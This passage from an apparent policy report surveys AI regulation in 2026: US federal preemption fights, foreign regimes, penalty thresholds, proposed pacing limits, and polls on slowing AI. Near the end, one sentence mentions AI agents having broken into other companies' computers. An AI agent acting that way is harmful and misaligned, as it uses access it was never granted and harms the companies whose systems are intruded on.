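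The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that there was still no consensus on what a final law should contain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. A bill would still need the signature of a president who wants companies to police themselves, or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

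### Should federal law override the states?

Congress can override state laws in an area it regulates, which lawyers call preemption. A federal law can set a ceiling, which state requirements may not exceed, or a floor that states may build on.

Those who want federal law to set a ceiling on state AI rules object to what they call a patchwork of state laws. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, which favors limited government, worries that differing state laws could disrupt innovation just when it matters most for American competitiveness. Critics reply that a national law may be weaker than the state laws it replaces. In 2025, the Senate rejected a broad ban on state AI rules by 99 votes to 1.

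Trump then tried to do something similar without Congress. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of December 11, 2025, that told federal agencies to challenge state laws obstructing a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order also threatened to withhold broadband money from states with laws that the Commerce Department considered onerous. In March the White House asked Congress to act. Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) quotes its proposal that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", although they could keep enforcing general laws on fraud and child protection. By June, the effort under the executive order had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands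 in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states from regulating how companies build AI for three years, but let them regulate how people use it. In exchange, the largest developers would have faced audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the ban on state rules would have covered a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

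The patchwork argument gives that draft little support, because state laws differ most on the use of AI, which the draft left to the states. On frontier development, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois share the same core template. Illinois also bars its cities and counties from writing AI rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still counts the state's law as part of an emerging patchwork, and a fourth state could depart from the template. So far, though, the states have mostly copied one another on frontier development, and some have loosened their rules on AI use without a federal order. In May 2026 Colorado repealed its broad 2024 law, then replaced it with narrower duties, such as disclosure and a right to have a person review important decisions.

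The first FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would have overridden state rules only on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the override would take effect immediately and never expire, while the private organizations meant to check developers would take years to set up. Until then, developers would have had neither state supervision nor a working federal substitute.

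In November Trahan changed course and proposed overriding only state laws that are weaker than the federal standard. All three major bills now leave stronger state laws in place. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Celeste Maloy, the only Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, praises it for leaving room for Utah's own safeguards. Opposition to overriding stronger state laws therefore comes partly from Republicans who want to protect their states' powers. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, including California's, and Congress has not settled the matter.

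### Japan and Britain put promotion first

Japan's AI law, which took full effect in September 2025, mainly encourages research and use. It set up a headquarters under the prime minister to write a national AI plan and asks companies to cooperate with the government. Officials may investigate when AI violates people's rights and may advise the companies responsible, but the law sets no fines. Older laws on privacy, copyright and crime still apply. Japan is relying on companies to take official advice seriously. Many large Japanese firms do, but a foreign developer with little business in Japan has less to fear from an unfavorable report.

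Britain began with a "pro-innovation approach", which its government published in March 2023. It set out five principles, such as safety and fairness, and asked existing regulators to apply them. The medicines regulator would handle medical AI and the financial regulator would handle AI in banks, so neither industry had to deal with a new authority. The weakness was that no regulator was responsible for general-purpose models.

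Britain has filled part of that gap without a statute. Its AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, usually with the developer's cooperation, but cannot stop a release. The Labour government that took office in 2024 promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but Britain still has no such law. Its proposed Manchester Compact would put some of the same aims into an international text first.

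### South Korea and China combine promotion with control

South Korea addressed both protection and innovation in one law, the AI Basic Act, which has been in force since January 22, 2026. The act supports data centers, training data and small AI companies. It also requires safeguards for "high-impact" uses in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, and companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks over the model's lifetime. Large foreign companies must have a representative in the country.

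South Korea's obligations resemble Europe's, but its penalties are much smaller. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any. This gives companies time to learn the rules but leaves the government with little leverage over a company that ignores them.

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 15, 2023, state that the country will give equal weight to development and security. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launching them publicly. In practice, this works much like approval before release, which U.S. policymakers are still debating. Many of the regulators' concerns are political, since the rules require content to uphold "core socialist values".

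An earlier draft of China's rules was stricter. The final version exempted companies and institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, which left research and internal use largely unrestricted. A Chinese laboratory may therefore wait longer than an American one to launch a chatbot at home, but it faces no comparable wait to train the model. China has no single law covering all AI, although an amendment to its cybersecurity law that took effect in January 2026 calls for supporting AI research and monitoring AI's risks more closely.

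### Test environments and relief for small firms

Regulatory sandboxes, or supervised trials, also let a company learn what the rules require before it invests too much. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows the sandbox's guidance in good faith is not fined for violations during the trial, but it remains liable for any harm to other people. The Omnibus allows the AI Office to run an EU-wide sandbox, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

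Some American proposals would suspend more rules for much longer. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill that would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations, renewable for up to ten years in total. A ten-year waiver is more like an exemption than a trial, because competitors and customers would come to depend on it.

The EU also makes compliance easier for smaller companies. They can file simpler technical documents and get preferential access to sandboxes. Maximum fines are set at a fixed amount or a percentage of revenue, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A small firm with revenue of €2 million therefore faces a maximum of €60,000, or 3 percent of its revenue, instead of €15 million. The Omnibus extends several of these advantages to firms with fewer than 750 employees and revenue of up to €150 million or assets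 of up to €129 million. This relief responds to the finding that fixed compliance costs burden small firms most, but a small firm's hiring tool can harm a person it wrongly rejects as much as a large firm's can.

A developer's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its frontier models are. The American states' threshold of $500 million in revenue exempts start-ups, but it could also exempt a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and has no product yet. A foreign developer that gives its models away might also earn too little to qualify. New York's original threshold, which was based on computing power, would have covered both.

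### Thresholds, penalties and dates

The table shows the main rules and commitments as of December 5, 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Tool | Threshold | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk uses | Duties before sale | Listed uses and regulated products | €15 million or 3% of revenue | December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028 |
| EU, largest general-purpose models | Testing and incident reports | 10^25 operations | €15 million or 3% of revenue | August 2, 2025; enforcement a year later |
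| California | Transparency | 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York | Transparency | $500 million in revenue for main duties | $1 million, then $3 million | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | Transparency and audits | $500 million in revenue for audits | Civil penalties | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
| United States, White House Accord | Voluntary checks | Six signatories | None | Signed September 29, 2026 |
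| Japan | Promotion and official advice | None | None | September 2025 |
| Britain | Principles for existing regulators | None | Only under other laws | March 2023 |
| South Korea | Promotion and safety duties | High-impact uses; 10^26 operations | 30 million won | January 22, 2026 |
| China | Assessment before public release | Services that could influence public opinion | Fines or suspension under other laws | August 15, 2023 |

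### Which rules limit the pace of development

None of the rules in the table limits how fast a company may improve its models. The EU can take a model off its market, but the developer can still train a larger one. China controls public release, and the American states penalize a company that hides what it is doing. As a side effect, these laws may slow a developer a little by making it spend time on tests.

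Several American bills would go further. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A government official, rather than the company, would decide when this conditional pause began. A separate bill from Rep. George Whitesides and others, written in response to the employees' statement on pacing, would have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation track how far AI is automating its own development, without limiting the pace.

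The SAFE AI Act is the first bill to provide for pacing directly. Hashim and colleagues quote a provision that would let the same center require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. For example, the center might forbid a company from using more than twice as much computing power for its next model as for its last. A limit on computing power would be easier to check than a limit on capabilities, which would depend on imprecise tests. The center could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research.

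Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it became law in March 2027, the pacing rules could not start until September 2028, although the emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately. If the center limited only American companies, opponents could raise all the objections to a unilateral slowdown. But the bill would not require the center to set limits. The center could hold that power in reserve until other countries agreed to similar limits, which would let American negotiators promise a limit their government could enforce.

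Bernie Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence permanently. The summary quoted by WLRN defines it as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". That definition might include models already on sale, depending on which tasks a court counted. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the campaign group Irreplaceable, told the Associated Press that pausing all frontier development would give a slow Congress time to legislate well.

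### Different rules across borders

Differences between these laws mostly create extra paperwork. A developer that discovers a serious incident on a Monday must tell New York by Thursday, while California allows about two weeks. The developer can satisfy both by meeting the shorter deadline, and companies can handle many other safety rules by following the strictest. China's political rules are harder to combine with other countries' expectations, so a developer may need a separate version of its model for China.

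Governments have also moved toward common rules without signing a treaty. New York adopted California's revenue threshold, and South Korea and California use the same threshold for computing power. SB 53, the Great American AI Act, the July FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft all define a catastrophe using thresholds of 50 people harmed and $1 billion in damage. A shared definition will make it easier for regulators to compare incidents. These rules do not require scientists in different countries to stop working together, but no study has yet measured whether they increase collaboration.

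Common standards can also exclude some countries. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the June draft would have had American agencies form coalitions with "like-minded governments" to promote American standards, and a summary expressly excluded China. Companies inside the coalition might have found it easier to trade and share research, while those in China would have faced another barrier, even though the bill did not slow American development.

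The broadest agreement so far favors light regulation. On September 2, 2026, all members of the G20, including China and Russia, endorsed nonbinding principles backed by the United States. The principles recommend rules for particular sectors and advise against new regulatory agencies, which the three main bills in Congress would create. *The AI Prosperity Compact*, which the G20 issued the same day, begins with productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress. Because countries can keep very different laws, the principles may have little effect on safety testing.

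Common testing would require more detailed work. The companies that signed the White House Accord are due to finish their minimum standards in January. If those standards also satisfy Illinois's auditors and the EU's AI Office, a developer could use one set of tests for all three, and regulators could compare the results. Otherwise the developer will have to prepare separate evidence for each, and when one regulator finds a danger, the others may have trouble recognizing it in their own files.

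## What the public and experts say when asked to choose

Opinion polls measure how much support a pause would have, not whether one would work.

### How fast Americans think AI is moving

A poll released by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research on October 8, 2026 found that 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats answered "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

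That party gap may be new. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question around the end of May, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. Differences in the two pollsters' methods could explain some of the change. But Trump publicly rejected a slowdown in September, and voters often follow their party's leader.

In February 2026, Pew Research Center also let people answer "not sure", and 16 percent did, according to *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. Sixty-three percent said "too quickly", almost the same as in the October poll, but only 19 percent called the pace about right and 2 percent too slow. Some people who tell pollsters the pace is fine may therefore have no firm view. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours that about a fifth of people choose "not sure" on some AI questions.

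Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported in 2023 that 72 percent of 1,001 voters polled already wanted slower AI development, while 8 percent wanted it faster. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution, commissioned the poll.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys of general attitudes to AI. In all five, more people were negative than positive, but the size of the gap depended on the answers offered. Pew asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. Fifty-two percent were more concerned, 9 percent were more excited, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, and offered no middle answer. Fifty-five percent said harm, and 34 percent said good.

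Roser left out online polls of volunteers because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 percent in Pew's random sample. YouGov and some of the other pollsters below use volunteer panels, so their exact percentages are less reliable.

### Questions that set safety against speed

Several pollsters have asked people to choose between caution and speed. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about independent safety standards for AI companies. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a Gallup question about keeping safety rules. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) covers a Fox News poll that asked which aim regulation should put first. An earlier poll, reported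 in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, gave staying ahead of China as the reason for speed. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports an Axios Harris poll question about mistakes.

| Poll | Cautious answer | Faster answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026, 1,202 adults | Require safety standards "even if it slows down AI development": 86% | Oppose them: 9% |
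| Fox News poll in Balara, May 2026, 1,002 voters | Put protecting the public first: 80% | Put promoting innovation first: 19% |
| Fox News, December 2025, 1,001 voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks: about 80% | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% |
| Gallup poll in Vigers and Lall, 2025, US adults | Keep rules on safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly: 80% | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules: 9% |
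| Axios Harris poll in The Daily Beast, May 2025 | Get AI right, even if progress is slower: 77% | Advance rapidly despite errors: 23% |

Respondents choose the cautious answer by a wide margin every time, but it is also the easier answer to give because none of these questions includes what people would lose by waiting. Someone who supports safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" might answer differently if the question included a two-year wait for a cancer drug.

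### Stopping, slowing and staying ahead of China

In September 2026, Quinnipiac also asked respondents to choose among four answers about what AI companies in the United States should do. Thirty percent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, 47 percent wanted them to slow down, 14 percent preferred the current pace, and 5 percent wanted a faster one, according to elbalad.news' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

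Other polls have found about twice as much support for a halt. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe. Common Dreams reported in September 2026 that more than two-thirds of over 1,300 likely voters agreed with Sanders's proposal to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The choice of answers probably explains more of the difference than the institute's wording, which may reflect its campaigning for restraint. People who can only accept or reject a pause tend to accept it, but many of them would settle for a slowdown if offered one.

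A CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted September 16–18, 2026, found the same preference for slowing over stopping. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most respondents also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. The United States can slow down and still do that only if China slows down too or if the US lead is already large enough. Few Americans believe it has such a lead. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June which country was more advanced, 12 percent said the United States, 36 percent said China, 18 percent said they were about equal, and a third were not sure.

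Change Research asked more directly about losing to China in an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, and that more Republicans favored the rules than opposed them. Swartz gives no percentages, so the majority may be small. The question was also about regulation in general, and fewer people might accept a complete halt if China might take the lead.

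The share of Americans who consider it important to lead in AI varies with which answers a survey counts. In the Gallup survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports 43 percent, but counts only people who called American leadership "extremely" or "very" important.

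### Support for acting with other countries

Americans are less united on international cooperation than on safety. In the May 2026 Fox News poll, 51 percent wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 percent wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, and six in ten Republicans favored acting alone.

Gallup found more enthusiasm for working with other countries when it asked how the country should advance its AI technology. Forty-two percent chose working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 percent chose a small group of the closest allies, and 14 percent chose working alone. These answers show support for joint development among friendly countries, so they are weak evidence of how people view a treaty with China.

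Fear of China could reduce public support for such a treaty. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, a plurality of Americans agreed that China's ruling party leading the world in AI would be a greater risk to their safety than the United States developing AI rapidly. The group concluded that the prospect of China leading could weaken support for restrictions, although only a minority favored rapid development. A pollster could ask directly about a treaty and describe inspections to half the sample, to test whether inspections make the treaty more acceptable.

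Many voters have wanted the United States to impose restraint on everyone. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reported on a June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans, also by the AI Policy Institute. Half thought the country should use its lead to stop anyone, itself included, from building powerful AI without safety restrictions and testing. Only 23 percent preferred to build it as fast as possible and outpace China. But 63 percent also wanted to outlaw exports of powerful models to potential adversaries, so the public, like Amodei, combined restraint with technology denial.

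### Whether people see protection and innovation as rivals

When pollsters ask about AI safety and American leadership separately, most Americans want both. In the Gallup survey, 80 percent would keep safety rules even if they slowed development and 79 percent wanted an American lead, so at least 59 percent must have given both answers. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports similar results from Quinnipiac. Eighty-one percent put safety before innovation and 69 percent thought it important to stay ahead of China, so at least half must have held both views.

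Some people who are optimistic about AI also want more regulation. In a summer 2026 survey of 1,320 adults, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. Even among those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43 percent agreed, ScienceBlog reported.

People still rank the aims. In the October AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. A forced choice therefore reflects real priorities, but it makes the two aims look more opposed than most people think they are.

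### Experiments with the wording

Comparisons between polls are rough because their questions, dates and samples differ. In 2023, for example, YouGov told Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter, and 58 to 61 percent supported a pause. Rethink Priorities told respondents that "some" leaders had signed, and 51 percent supported a pause. The wording may explain the difference, or the two organizations may have reached different people.

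Researchers can avoid this problem by giving different messages to randomly chosen groups in one survey. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early American experiment of this kind from 2018. People read different messages about AI competition with China, then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. Most messages made little difference, and people tended to agree with both statements about equally. But a message about the dangers of an arms race reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. People who read it were also more likely to think the country could not do both.

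The experiment suggests that many people see no conflict between competing and cooperating until someone points one out, and that a warning about racing can weaken support for it. The experiment is too old to show how Americans would react now.

### Seven countries, including China

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a larger experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". It was written by governments or technology firms, and it applied nationally or internationally. Because these features were combined at random, Lundgren and Tallberg could estimate how much each affected people's choices.

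People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 percent of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. Both proposals had the same aim in about 43 percent of pairs, which pulls these figures toward 50. When the aims differed, people must have picked safety roughly 60 percent of the time.

That is a much smaller majority than the 80 percent in the Fox News poll, partly because people were weighing other features at the same time. The main results also include people who failed an attention check, and careless answers push the result toward an even split. Still, a voter who puts safety first in a one-line question may accept less of it when they like other parts of a proposal.

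International rules were more popular than national ones overall, but by only about three points. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The public therefore did not favor international regulation in the two countries whose agreement would matter most to a coordinated pause. However, the proposals covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and did not include a limit on training frontier models.

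Chinese respondents supported regulating AI about as strongly as British and American ones did, and more strongly than people in the other four countries. They leaned toward safety over innovation, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. People can support regulation and still be enthusiastic about the technology. A 2025 Edelman survey found that 54 percent of people in China embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17 percent in the United States, according to Semafor's *China’s trust of AI is higher than the US’* (2025). The South China Morning Post reported that fewer than 10 percent of Chinese respondents in a 2026 University College London survey worried that AI would make jobs harder to find.

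The few Chinese surveys that asked about a pause are older and found less support than American ones. About a year after the 2023 open letter, 35 percent of students surveyed at elite Chinese universities agreed with pausing large-scale AI systems and 43 percent disagreed. In a Center for Long-Term AI survey of people in China, 27 percent supported a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, but 91 percent wanted mandatory ethics and safety rules for every large model in public services. A Chinese official who rejected a pause but accepted safety rules would have been close to public opinion, as far as these samples represent it.

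China is also part of a wider regional pattern. In Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while those in Europe and North America were more nervous. Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that most Americans consider AI's current effect on society mixed, while 35 percent consider it negative and 10 percent positive. If governments follow public opinion, they may disagree about slowing AI development even when they trust one another.

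### What researchers and officials think

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) asked machine-learning researchers how important various problems were for companies and governments to manage carefully, on a scale up to 3. They gave the risks of competition between the United States and China an average of 1.77, while the American public gave them 2.52. Some researchers may have seen the danger but doubted that anyone could manage it. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, led by Katja Grace, respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Both surveys took place before AI agents had broken into other companies' computers, and many researchers may think differently now.

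Experts and the public seem closer on regulation. More than half of each group told the Pew Research Center (2025) that they worried more about the American government regulating AI too little than too much.

There is even less evidence about officials. The experiment by Furnas and colleagues included American policymakers, but it asked about joint research with China, and no public survey appears to have asked policymakers in both countries about a joint slowdown. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking AI experts in the United States and China which risks they see and which methods could best address each one. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but suggests that some unexpected agreement might emerge between experts in the two countries. The answers would be useful for deciding when a pause could end.
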